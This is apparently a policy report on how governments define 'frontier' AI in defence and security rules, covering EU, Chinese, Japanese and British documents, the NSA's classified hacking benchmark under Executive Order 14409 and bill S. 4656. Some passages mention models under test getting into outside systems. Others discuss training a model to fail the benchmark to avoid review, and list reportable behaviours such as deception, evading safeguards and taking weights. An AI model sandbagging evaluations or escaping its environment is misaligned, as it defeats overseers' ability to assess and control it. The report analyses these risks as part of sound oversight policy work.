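A European firm that built a planning system around Claude Fable 5.2 might easily satisfy the cost limit, since a software licence could be a small part of the price. The design condition is harder to meet, because Anthropic alone decides how its model is trained and what it refuses to do. The firm would probably need at least the right and the ability to replace Claude with another model. If a government bought Claude itself as the "artificial intelligence", the purchase seems unlikely to qualify.

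Inside a ten-kilogram drone, the model is part of a first-category product. If a company sold the same model separately, it could fall into the second category, which has the stricter condition. The regulation is about keeping control of equipment in a crisis rather than measuring danger. The Pentagon, which did not want its own suppliers to set limits, reached a similar criterion in its dispute with Anthropic.

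In October 2025 the Commission followed with a roadmap that asks member states to make at least 40 percent of their defence purchases jointly by the end of 2027. It also proposed a European anti-drone defence network, to be fully working by the same date. Both depend more on small, fast recognition models than on top-ranked language models.

### Two Chinese words and their English translations

The Chinese word usually translated as "frontier" is *qianyan*, written with the characters for "front" and "edge". Soldiers use it for the forward edge of a defended position, but in planning documents it mostly refers to the front line of research.

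China's five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 lists seven *qianyan* ("frontier") fields of science and technology. "New-generation AI" comes first, followed by fields such as quantum information, brain science and deep-space exploration. The AI entry covers basic theory, specialised chips, open-source software for deep learning, and work on speech, images and language. The planners used "frontier" for a broad area in which they wanted breakthroughs, which would include a drone's AI model, though readers of an English translation may think it refers only to the few strongest chatbots.

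The newer Western sense also exists in Chinese. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework for managing the risks of *qianyan* AI, by which they meant highly capable general-purpose models. So a translator has to tell from context whether "frontier" refers to a field, a model or, in a military text, a position near the enemy.

China's 2017 plan used the label *xin yi dai* ("new generation"), which has since spread to products. In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI Plus" policy, which aims to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its target is for more than 70 percent of potential users to have adopted "new-generation" smart devices, AI agents and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. Here the phrase has little to do with how a model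 ranks against others, so a phone running a modest model could count. Most people who read the phrase in the usual American sense of "next-generation" would miss this.

The Communist Party's recommendations for the 2026 to 2030 plan, which party leaders adopted in October 2025, emphasise putting AI to use. They call for carrying out AI Plus across the board, and their military section calls for faster development of unmanned and "intelligent" combat forces and of ways to counter them. The National People's Congress approved the plan in March 2026. Chinese writers more often refer to strong models as *da moxing*, "large models", a term that also covers models that are not among the best. The lack of a Chinese equivalent of "frontier AI race" in the recommendations therefore doesn't mean that the leadership is uninterested in strong models.

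Binding rules in China use yet another term, "generative AI". The 2023 measures cover services that produce text, images, audio or video for the public in China. If such a service could influence public opinion, its provider must pass a security assessment and register the algorithm. Moonshot's public chatbot comes under these rules because of what it produces and who can use it. The rules don't cover the drone's model or a language model that an army uses internally.

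The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Chinese standards and cybersecurity bodies released in September 2025, comes closer to a scale of capability. It suggests grading a system's risk by where people use it, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. Only the intelligence criterion resembles a frontier test, and the framework gives no score or compute figure for it. An ordinary model that runs a power grid could therefore rank as riskier than a more capable one that writes advertisements. The framework is guidance, so a developer faces no penalty for grading its own model low.

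### What the Chinese military's tenders show

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes some of its purchasing notices, which are the best public evidence of the words its buyers use. Its general term is *zhinenghua*, translated as "intelligentised", which means building AI into weapons, command and logistics. The term describes a direction for the whole force and sets no requirement for a model.

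Researchers at CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, found 343 AI-related contracts among about 66,000 PLA purchasing records from 2020. They sorted the contracts by use, into categories such as autonomous vehicles, reconnaissance, maintenance, electronic warfare and target recognition. A buyer who specifies the use doesn't need a term like "frontier". In a later study, CSET collected 2,857 award notices for AI work from 2023 and 2024, and many of the winners came from outside the traditional state-owned arms industry.

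More recently, some buyers have named the model they want. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen PLA tenders that year referred to DeepSeek, and one to Alibaba's Qwen. Both companies publish weights, so a military contractor can use their models without their cooperation. A brand name is easy for bidders to follow, but it ties the PLA to a model that a competitor may soon overtake.

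These notices are a partial record, because the PLA restricts access to many of its tenders and would have good reason to hide the most sensitive ones. The lack of a public performance threshold is therefore weak evidence that none exists. Without a public one, American officials can't compare their definition of a frontier model with a Chinese military one.

### Japan's test for AI in weapons

Japan's defence ministry is one of the few outside the United States to have published a test that determines which AI projects must pass a review. Its June 2025 guideline covers research and development of equipment that uses AI. Officials class a project as high-risk or low-risk according to how much the AI affects the equipment's destructive power. High-risk projects must pass a legal and policy review and then a technical review. The legal and policy review includes checking whether people will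 remain in control.

Under the guideline, a drone project is high-risk if the drone carries a weapon and its model influences what the weapon hits. A project whose model only helps an unarmed drone land would be low-risk. A project using Claude Fable 5.2 could be in either category, since a developer might build the model into a targeting system or use it to write manuals. The guideline works much like the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but it applies earlier, during research, and also covers systems that don't select targets by themselves.

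### Buying, testing and negotiating across borders

In its June letter, the British ministry promised to match allies' purchasing approach where possible. Three months later, the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026) said that Taskforce RAID and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would work together on "trusted, interoperable capabilities".

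British officials could want Claude Fable 5.2 because it was at the frontier, while the supply-chain designation kept their American partners from buying it in the ordinary way. A joint system built around Claude would have been useless to the American side. The two governments can still agree on data formats and let each side use its own model, which is another argument for contracts like Arondite's. They would then have to test the system with each model, because two models can give different advice from the same intelligence.

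Shared definitions matter less for testing if the testers can agree on a particular model. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes ran a first joint exercise for an international network of these institutes. They chose Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights were public, and did not have to settle whether it was near enough to the frontier. They tested its general knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to make up facts.

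Test results for a named model are comparable only if testers also use the same version, settings and tools, as the two very different scores for GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 show. The British ministry has set itself the harder task of exploring, with the AI Security Institute, ways to "rapidly evaluate any model, from any supplier for any task". This would cover the drone's model, for which the institute's usual questions about hacking and biology are irrelevant. An ally could reuse the results only if it planned to use the model for the same job.

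Definitions are harder to avoid in arms-control talks, because a state that agrees to a ban needs to know what it is giving up. Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for more than a decade. In 2018 and again in 2022, China proposed a definition with five features, and it would ban weapons that have all five. Such a weapon is lethal, acts without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, strikes indiscriminately, and learns in ways that take it beyond what people expect.

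The drone is an autonomous weapon under the American directive if it finds and attacks a truck without human approval. Under the Chinese definition, it would fall outside the ban if it had an "abort" button or if its model stopped learning after leaving the factory, as most models do. Two governments could therefore announce support for banning autonomous weapons and continue to build this drone.

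Cole and Wilkinson cite a July 2026 attack in which a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians, reportedly the first documented deaths of that kind in the war. Whether the Chinese definition covers that drone depends on facts that an outsider would struggle to establish from the wreckage, such as whether its crew could have recalled it. No definition of frontier AI would help, because the answer depends on the authority its operators gave the software, not on how well the software scores on tests.

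Negotiators have had more success when they left the technology undefined and agreed instead on who should control a particular decision. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement applies equally to a large language model, a small classifier and a set of hand-written rules. Compliance is also almost impossible to verify, which may be one reason both sides could accept it.

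| Document | Term | Test | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Strategic Defence Review, 2025 | "Novel technologies" | Left to officials | A target of 10 percent of equipment spending |
| UK defence leaders' letter, 2026 | "Frontier AI models" | None | An aim to supply staff with them |
| UK Defence Investment Plan, 2026 | "Transformational AI" | None | Part of a £100m budget line |
| NATO AI strategy, 2024 | AI in general | None for advanced models | Six principles of responsible use |
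| EU SAFE regulation, 2025 | "Artificial intelligence" | Who controls the design, and where the parts come from | Access to defence loans |
| China's AI Plus policy, 2025 | "New-generation" devices and agents | No performance level | Adoption targets for 2027 and 2030 |
| China's AI safety framework, 2025 | Grades of risk | Setting, intelligence and scale of use | Voluntary precautions |
| Japan's defence guideline, 2025 | "High-risk" AI equipment | Effect on destructive power | Legal and technical reviews |
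| China's proposal in Geneva, 2018 and 2022 | "Unacceptable" autonomous weapons (the 2022 wording) | Five features, all required | A ban, if other states agree |

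## The classified threshold for a "covered frontier model", from June 2026

In June 2026, the United States adopted a secret test for deciding which AI models count as "covered frontier models". Under Executive Order 14409, the National Security Agency (NSA) measures how well models can break into computer systems, and its director decides which ones qualify. A developer can then let the government examine such a model before release. Japan's defence ministry, by contrast, published the test that decides which of its AI projects need a review, so developers can work out the answer in advance.

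### Why hacking became the test

Most large programs contain flaws, some of which let attackers in. Flaws the maker doesn't know about are especially useful to attackers because nobody has written a fix. Anthropic discovered that its Claude Mythos model could find thousands of such flaws in widely used software, faster than defenders could repair them. The company hadn't set out to build a hacking tool, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). It delayed the release and gave a preview version to 150 organisations and experts in cyber defence so they could start repairs.

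Davis Wright Tremaine also links the order to evidence that attackers were using AI. Google's threat analysts had reported their first case of an attacker using an AI-developed technique to exploit an unpublished flaw. The security company CrowdStrike had counted 89 percent more attacks by AI-using adversaries than a year earlier. The Google case is better evidence, since CrowdStrike's figure could rise just because more attackers had started using AI, even for tasks like writing convincing emails.

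The Commerce Department was already testing models before release. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation had voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and in May it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Its testing covers biological and chemical weapons as well as hacking. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that the June order kept Commerce involved but gave the deciding role to the head of an intelligence agency.

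President Trump refused to sign an earlier version in May, hours before the planned ceremony, because he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. That version gave the government up to 90 days with a model, and the one he signed on 2 June gives it 30. Davis Wright Tremaine found no other substantive difference, so both versions included the classified threshold.

### Section 3, step by step

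Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the scheme. Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the scheme with help from other offices.

They had to begin with a "classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". Trump didn't define those capabilities. In a common test of this kind, a model has to find a hidden flaw in a program and write code that exploits it. The NSA may well be testing something harder, such as taking over a whole network.

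The agencies then had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The order sets no minimum size or training compute and doesn't require the model to be general-purpose. On its wording alone, a small model capable only of hacking could qualify.

The NSA's director makes the determination. The director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, and may consult others in the Department of War, but none of them has a veto. The Commerce Department isn't named among them, although its centre had the most experience of testing unreleased models with their developers.

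The phrase "such a determination" follows a clause about setting the threshold, so the director could be determining the threshold, whether each model is covered, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as both, which seems the practical reading because somebody has to decide individual cases.

A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". Those partners may also get the model before the public does. If they had it for a month, the government might first see it two months before the public.

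The developer and the government choose the partners together. The aim is to give organisations that run critical infrastructure a head start on finding and fixing their own flaws. In section 2, Trump also told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". So the label applies to models that the government wants to examine early and also make available to defenders.

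Section 3 ends by barring officials from treating anything in the section as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This does not affect their powers under other laws. In June the government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, and worked with the company on security before letting the models return, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

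Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck told SecureWorld (*Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*) that voluntary review is "the legal ceiling" unless Congress acts, because no existing statute clearly lets the president compel a developer to submit a model. He is probably right about compulsory submission, but a government that can block a model's sale has other ways to persuade its developer to cooperate.

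### One skill, whatever the size

The new category differs from both of President Biden's definitions in what officials measure and in who can check the answer:

| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | October 2024 memorandum | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials measure | Training compute, as the interim test | Overall performance on benchmarks | Hacking ability |
| Is the line public? | Yes, 10^26 operations | Partly, since "near" has no number | No |
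| Could a very small model qualify? | No | Yes, if it performed near the best | Yes |
| Can the developer apply it alone? | Yes | Roughly | No |
| Consequence for developers | Compulsory reports | Voluntary tests | Voluntary access before release |

Unlike the 2024 definition, a fixed hacking threshold would keep covering a dangerous model after better ones came out, though the director could raise the threshold.

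The framework that officials built on the order may add other criteria to the order's test of one skill. People briefed at the White House on 4 August told Axios that it covers only closed models that are state-of-the-art and could endanger national security. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also reported that neither "state-of-the-art" nor a national security risk was clearly defined. If the account is accurate, whether a model is covered depends partly on how it compares with other models.

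A cheap model built for hacking might then pass the NSA's benchmark but fall outside the framework because it was mediocre at everything else. This could easily happen, as Google said in July that it had given the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber, a security model that shares the "Flash" name with the company's cheaper models.

Claude Fable 5.2 is probably a covered frontier model. It is closed, it led a major ranking in November, and the government had considered its predecessor, Fable 5, sensitive enough for export controls. But outsiders can't confirm the designation or find out how the NSA ran the test. The agency might have tested the bare model or the product with Anthropic's safety filters, and it might have allowed ten minutes per task or ten days. These choices could determine whether a model meets the threshold.

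Nothing in the order exempts Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the NSA can download the weights and test them without asking Moonshot. But according to Axios, the framework excludes open models and is not to restrict them after release. The 30-day window would have been useless once the weights were public. Moonshot is also unlikely to show an unreleased model to an American spy agency. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that other foreign developers might face objections at home if they did so.

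The exclusion leaves a large gap because the government gets an early look only at closed models, even though developers can withdraw those after release and nobody can recall an open-weight model. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies at the August meeting they were considering an extension to open-weight models.

The drone's model would score zero because it can't write code or operate a computer network, so it would fall outside this category even if it could guide a bomb.

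### What happened after the deadline

On 3 August the White House announced that officials had finished the framework on time, but it did not publish the text. The benchmark and the threshold are classified under the order, but the framework is not. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) quotes an official as saying this doesn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies joined them at the meeting the day after the announcement, while companies that weren't invited had to rely on leaks.

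According to those leaks, the government would keep a submitted model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review. They encouraged companies to submit versions close to public release instead of early ones. This makes the results more relevant to what the public will get, but leaves the developer little time to fix any problem the NSA finds.

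Nobody outside the process knew which organisations could become trusted partners, or whether allied governments could. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the EU declined to comment and Britain didn't reply. The British defence ministry had promised its staff "Frontier US models" that June, so it had a large stake in whether allied governments could qualify.

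Later in August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in Maryland, "We want access to all the models". The agency therefore also wants access to models below its threshold. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* noted that "access" could mean using a model through the developer's own service, running a copy on government computers, or receiving it for security tests. Kosiba didn't say whether any company had handed over an unreleased model under the order.

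### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed that models under test had got into outside systems. It applies to companies "training and deploying frontier models", in the words of Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, whose account mentions no compute figure, benchmark or link to the NSA's designation. The signatories agreed to four layers of control:

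1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that checks the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the other three.

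Without an official definition, each company presumably decides which of its models are frontier models. That may do little harm while all six firms want to look responsible. But if a company later wanted to avoid the cost of auditing a cheap model, it could argue that the model wasn't at the frontier, and there would be no official definition to prove it wrong.

The accord creates no legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that it refers vaguely to later laws or regulations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it but called it only "a start".

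### The cryptography requests

In early December it emerged that the government's dealings with developers might extend beyond reviewing finished models. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and the Commerce Department's centre that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the administration asked them to pause this work, partly because it feared China would steal it. It was unclear whether all three companies did so.

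VandeHei also reported that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models and that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". He compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime", but still approved of how the government handled the encryption problem. The article does not name the models or the legal authority, and its sources are anonymous, so it is hard to tell whether the government formally refused the models or only hinted strongly.

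The NSA replied on 8 December that it "is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" and was helping the companies defend themselves against foreign spies (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). This is a general denial. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research.

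A request to pause research doesn't clearly fall under section 3, which covers models and their release. The licensing bar doesn't forbid such a request, because a request isn't a requirement. Outsiders can't tell whether skill at breaking codes counts towards the NSA's threshold, but it probably does, since the agency breaks codes itself.

### The case for secrecy, and how far it reaches

Trump gave no reason in the order for classifying the benchmark, but there are two good ones. Attackers would learn from published tasks which abilities the NSA considers most dangerous, and might discover flaws that the agency knows about in real systems. Foreign spies could use a public list of the models that passed to choose which ones to steal.

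The other reason is that developers can train their models for a known test, and some may want a low score to avoid the review. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model to fail them while keeping its other hacking skills. The NSA would then clear a model that was just as dangerous in practice.

These arguments justify hiding only the tasks and perhaps the exact pass mark. The NSA could announce that a model is covered if it can break into a well-defended company network without human help, and an attacker would learn very little from that. Publishing the rules on confidentiality or the choice of partners seems even less likely to help anyone cheat. Forlini couldn't establish whether security was the reason for withholding the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

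Secrecy also works less well against the large developers it is meant to constrain. A large developer that submits several models a year learns which ones qualify and can gradually estimate the threshold, while a start-up with one model learns nothing about it until it asks. Nolan (2026) reported complaints from smaller developers that Washington might be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

Public oversight is weak at every stage. The NSA helps write the test, and its director applies the threshold. A company that disagrees can't see the benchmark, and under section 5 the order gives it no right it can enforce in court. The NSA also looks for flaws in foreign networks, so it has its own reasons to want early access to a model that finds them, whatever the risk to the public. According to Defense One, The New York Times reported that the NSA was trying out Mythos on networks belonging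 to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, made a related complaint about the designation: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." This is true of models the NSA can already use, because it can test them at any time. The complaint matters less for an unreleased closed model, which the agency needs the developer's help to test properly. A label applied after release has few direct consequences under the order, because the access period is over by then. It could have more if a later contract or export rule used the term.

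The director can also change the threshold without announcing it. Davis Wright Tremaine warned that the government could widen or narrow its reviews with no public notice, and Ropes & Gray noted that developers may not know beforehand whether a model qualifies. Being able to change the threshold quickly is useful, since European officials debated their published compute threshold for well over a year without changing it, and models' hacking skills have improved faster than that. But the director could act quickly and still announce that the threshold had moved, and roughly in which direction, without releasing any of the tasks.

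The order tests for hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would never become a covered frontier model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a wider shift from AI safety towards security since Biden's order. The strongest general-purpose models tend to be good at both coding and biology, so a hacking test will probably catch most of them. It would miss specialised biology models, for which Biden had set a separate, lower compute threshold. The Commerce Department's tests and the September accord cover biological risks, but both depend on developers' voluntary cooperation.

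The scheme is formally voluntary, but Ropes & Gray think voluntary programmes with wide participation tend to harden into standards that everyone has to meet, and Davis Wright Tremaine raised the possibility of "soft mandates". The June export controls give these worries some force, since companies know what happened to Mythos 5 and may fear similar treatment if they turn down a review. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, argued that with only 30 days developers can take part "without delaying new model releases". That may be true of the review itself, but if VandeHei's report of rejected models is right, a developer could face a much longer delay after the 30 days.

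The scheme could also be too weak. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that important developers might not take part, that the criteria might be too narrow, and that the review might be too short to reveal the risks. Because the scheme is secret, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether it is too strict or too lenient for a particular company.

### Outside assessors and published criteria

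On 9 October the Federation of American Scientists published two proposals by Mingyan (Iris) Liu for fixing the scheme without making the benchmark public. Liu's main concern was that one official both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes.

Liu proposed that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as independent assessors. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, work mainly for the government under long-term contracts. Several already have secure buildings, cleared staff and experience in AI and cybersecurity. They take no money from the developers whose models they would assess, so they have no financial stake in the result. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Liu accepted that the extra step would take time and money but thought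 the existing contracts made this manageable.

The assessors would be independent of the developers but less independent of the government, because they depend on contracts with the department that includes the NSA. A centre might hesitate to report that its largest customer had set the threshold badly. It could still catch technical errors, such as a test that gave the model too little time or left a safety filter on, and these are probably more common than bad faith. Congress could make the assessors more independent by having them report to it as well.

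Under the other proposal, the Commerce Department's standards institute would consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A regional water company could then see whether it had a case for early access, and a software firm could find out why a competitor had received a model first. This reform would be easier to adopt because the criteria would reveal nothing about how the NSA tests a model.

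## Security directives and defence bills of 2026

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, uses the word "frontier" without setting any test for it. Three days earlier, Trump had ordered a classified test for "covered frontier models". NSPM-11 replaced President Biden's NSM-25 and dropped the earlier memorandum's benchmark definition of a frontier AI model. Congress was drafting defence legislation in the same weeks. One senator wanted the defence secretary to designate frontier models, while the committees writing the annual defence bill mostly used other terms.

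### Undefined phrases and their duties

The memorandum had two aims, according to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). Trump wanted the military and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster, and he wanted better protection against foreign theft and manipulation. The White House text uses superlatives for both:

| Phrase | Duty | Due |
|---|---|---|
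| "Most advanced frontier models" | Make them broadly available to national security staff | "Without delay" |
| "Most cutting-edge capabilities" | Adapt commercial or open-source AI from large and small suppliers | No date |
| "Next-generation AI systems" | Plan secure computing facilities that can run them | 90 days (3 September) |
| "Most advanced AI models" | Change purchasing so that agencies can quickly take them on from several vendors | 120 days (3 October) |
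| "Most cutting-edge AI technologies" | Form partnerships with willing companies to protect them, including from distillation | 120 days (3 October) |

The availability duty is the hardest to check, because "broadly" is as vague as "most advanced". An agency that gives 50,000 people the fifth-ranked model and an agency that gives 500 people the top-ranked model could both report success.

The purchasing duty has a date, but its scope is unclear. Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, a law firm's summary, describes it as covering "advanced AI models", without the word "most". That is a much larger group, since almost any current language model is advanced by the standards of 2023. The difference matters to suppliers of mid-ranking models, and the memorandum doesn't settle which version applies.

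"Cutting-edge" in the protection duty probably covers more than "most advanced" in the purchasing duty, because an agency can buy only what a company will sell, while a foreign spy may be more interested in an unreleased model or a new training method. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, would have deserved protection for months before anyone could buy it. The partnerships are voluntary, so officials can work out with each company what needs protection.

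"Next-generation" here refers to future models. A secure data centre takes years to build, and the models it will run may not exist when construction starts. Planners can work without defining those models, but they need to estimate the chips and electricity the models will require.

### What the memorandum defines instead

Trump did define several properties that he wanted AI systems to have. In slightly simplified form, they are:

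- **Reliability:** the system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- **Robustness:** it keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including some it wasn't meant for.
- **Steerability:** people can shape its internal behaviour towards a given set of objectives.
- **Controllability:** people can monitor what it does and correct it when necessary.
- **AI security:** suitable protections keep the system confidential, intact and available, from design to deployment.

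The drone's model is reliable if it finds trucks in the conditions its contract specifies, robust if it still finds them in fog, and controllable if an operator can see what it is following and call it off. None of these properties depends on how a model ranks. Claude Fable 5.2 could lead every benchmark and still not be controllable if an agency gave it a task and kept no record of its actions.

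The duty to ensure these properties covers "all AI technologies adopted", so it applies to the drone's model too. The memorandum therefore sets requirements for how a system behaves and who can control it, but leaves agencies to judge how advanced the system should be. This is roughly the reverse of NSM-25, which defined the frontier by performance and put its rules on use in a separate framework.

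The drafters may have left out a definition of "frontier" because any definition would have started an argument, so the omission may not reflect a philosophy. Trump also ordered a classified annex, which could contain a definition.

The definitions that the memorandum does include describe abilities without saying how much of each is enough. Trump gave the NSA and others 120 days to submit standard testing methods, which could supply the missing measurements. The definition of controllability also doesn't say who must be able to monitor and correct the system. A system would count as controllable if its supplier watched every answer and could intervene at any moment, but another part of the memorandum forbids the supplier from having that power.

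### The vendor clause and the termination clause

The vendor clause directs agencies to ensure that no company or adversary has the "capability" to block, disable, degrade or secretly change an AI system that troops and intelligence staff depend on. Because the clause refers to capability rather than intent, a supplier's promise not to interfere may not be enough.

A company that runs a model in its own data centre can always cut off access, even if the contract makes that a breach and sets a penalty. To prevent this, an agency would need its own copy on its own computers. Anthropic couldn't switch off the copies of Claude on the Pentagon's systems, according to its evidence in the California case. The drone's model would normally pass on this point too, because it runs on a chip in the aircraft, unless the maker can send it updates remotely. Kimi K3.1 Pro would pass easily, since Moonshot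 can't control downloaded weights, but Congress's ban on certain foreign AI probably excludes it.

The phrase "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" comes after "materially modify" and may apply only to modifications. If so, a supplier might never be allowed to disable a system, even with the government's approval, and an ordinary licence that expires after a year could be a problem. It makes more sense to apply the phrase to the whole list, although the grammar doesn't require it.

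Under the termination clause, agency heads responsible for national security systems must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. They can terminate for default, which means the government holds that the contractor failed to perform, and the contractor may have to pay the extra cost of a replacement. They can also terminate for convenience, which means the government no longer wants the contract and pays for work already done.

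The clause also applies to subcontractors, so a software firm that builds a planning tool on someone else's model could lose that model because of the developer's conduct. Hegseth found that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, but the clause doesn't require agencies to make such a finding about a developer. It also doesn't specify how many incidents make a pattern, or whether a company may respond before it loses the work.

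A supplier whose model has fallen behind is unlikely to lose a contract under this clause. The instruction to provide the most advanced models is addressed to agencies, so a company with a mediocre model isn't violating it. A supplier that kept a way to switch off its model would be at much greater risk of losing its contract, however good the model was.

An agency head can grant a waiver for up to a year where national security requires it, including for urgent operations, testing, and sharing intelligence about threats. The NSA might use a waiver to keep testing a model from a company whose other contracts had ended. The text doesn't specify whether waivers are renewable, but models change so fast that even one could cover several generations of a product.

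The agency head must report each waiver in writing to two of the president's assistants within 30 days, but doesn't have to report it to Congress. By contrast, the 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to tell Congress's defence committees within 30 days when it waives its directive on autonomous weapons. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) note in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, that this notice must be unclassified and give the reasons for the waiver.

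### The September and October deadlines

The most visible item due on 3 September was an update of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions needed updating because people couldn't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. No updated directive seems to have appeared publicly by early December, though the department may have issued one without publishing it. In that case Congress should know, because the 2024 defence act requires the department to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, as Basumallik and colleagues explain.

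This update matters more for the drone than anything in the memorandum about frontier models, because a small change in what counts as selecting a target could decide whether the drone needs a senior review. Trump also ordered a yearly review of the directive, whose 2023 revision came more than ten years after its first version.

A new policy for AI in national security systems was due on the same day. It was needed because Trump had rescinded NSM-25 and its "associated guidance", which presumably included the companion framework on uses of AI. Unless agencies kept following those rules voluntarily, there was a gap in the rules from 5 June until the replacement took effect. Trump wanted the new policy to follow the civilian rules in M-25-21 where appropriate, which would again mean sorting AI by its use.

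Other items would be less visible to the public. The annex is classified, and the purchasing reforms are mostly internal. White House officials had to review the testing methods and a joint security strategy, both due on 3 October, before publication. The memorandum doesn't require agencies to announce that they have finished, so a lack of news is poor evidence that they missed a deadline.

The purchasing reforms may also need redoing once the assessment team required by the 2026 defence act writes its own guidelines for buying models. Basumallik and colleagues found it unclear how, or whether, the department would coordinate the guidelines with the 120-day review.

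### S. 4656 and the secretary's designation

Two experts in CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* also considered what Congress should do next. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had introduced one proposal on 2 June, three days before the memorandum. Her bill, S. 4656, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), went to the Armed Services Committee.

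The bill defines a "frontier artificial intelligence model" as a general-purpose model, foundation model or other large-scale model that the defence secretary designates as significant for national security because of its "scale, capability, operational use, or potential for misuse". The secretary consults the Pentagon's chief AI officer and, as appropriate, the commerce secretary.

Any one of the four grounds is enough, and "operational use" could apply to almost every language model the military relies on. The definition could therefore include an old model that runs a supply system but exclude a new one that tops every ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro could both qualify. The drone's model is small and narrow, so it fails the first test and does not qualify despite its use in combat.

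Designation matters because any company that develops or provides such a model to the department under a contract becomes a "covered contractor". Its contract must then include a clause on reporting incidents:

| Incident | First report |
|---|---|
| Theft of model weights or unauthorised access to them, including attempts by the model itself | 72 hours |
| Attempts by a foreign adversary to get at sensitive information or systems, for example through insiders | 72 hours |
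| A compromised supply chain that could affect the department's model | 72 hours |
| Tampering with training data, safety filters, monitoring or updates | 72 hours |
| Discovery of a serious vulnerability or backdoor | 7 days |
| Worrying behaviour that the company hasn't already disclosed to the department | 7 days |
| Anything else on which the secretary needs prompt notice | None given |

"Worrying behaviour" includes deception, evading safeguards and acting without authorisation. It also includes a material increase in a model's ability to hack, to help with chemical or biological weapons, or to automate AI research. A developer might therefore have to file a report just because its new model was much better than the last one. The clause would in effect give the Pentagon early notice of frontier advances. Biden's 2023 order had obtained such notice through a compute threshold.

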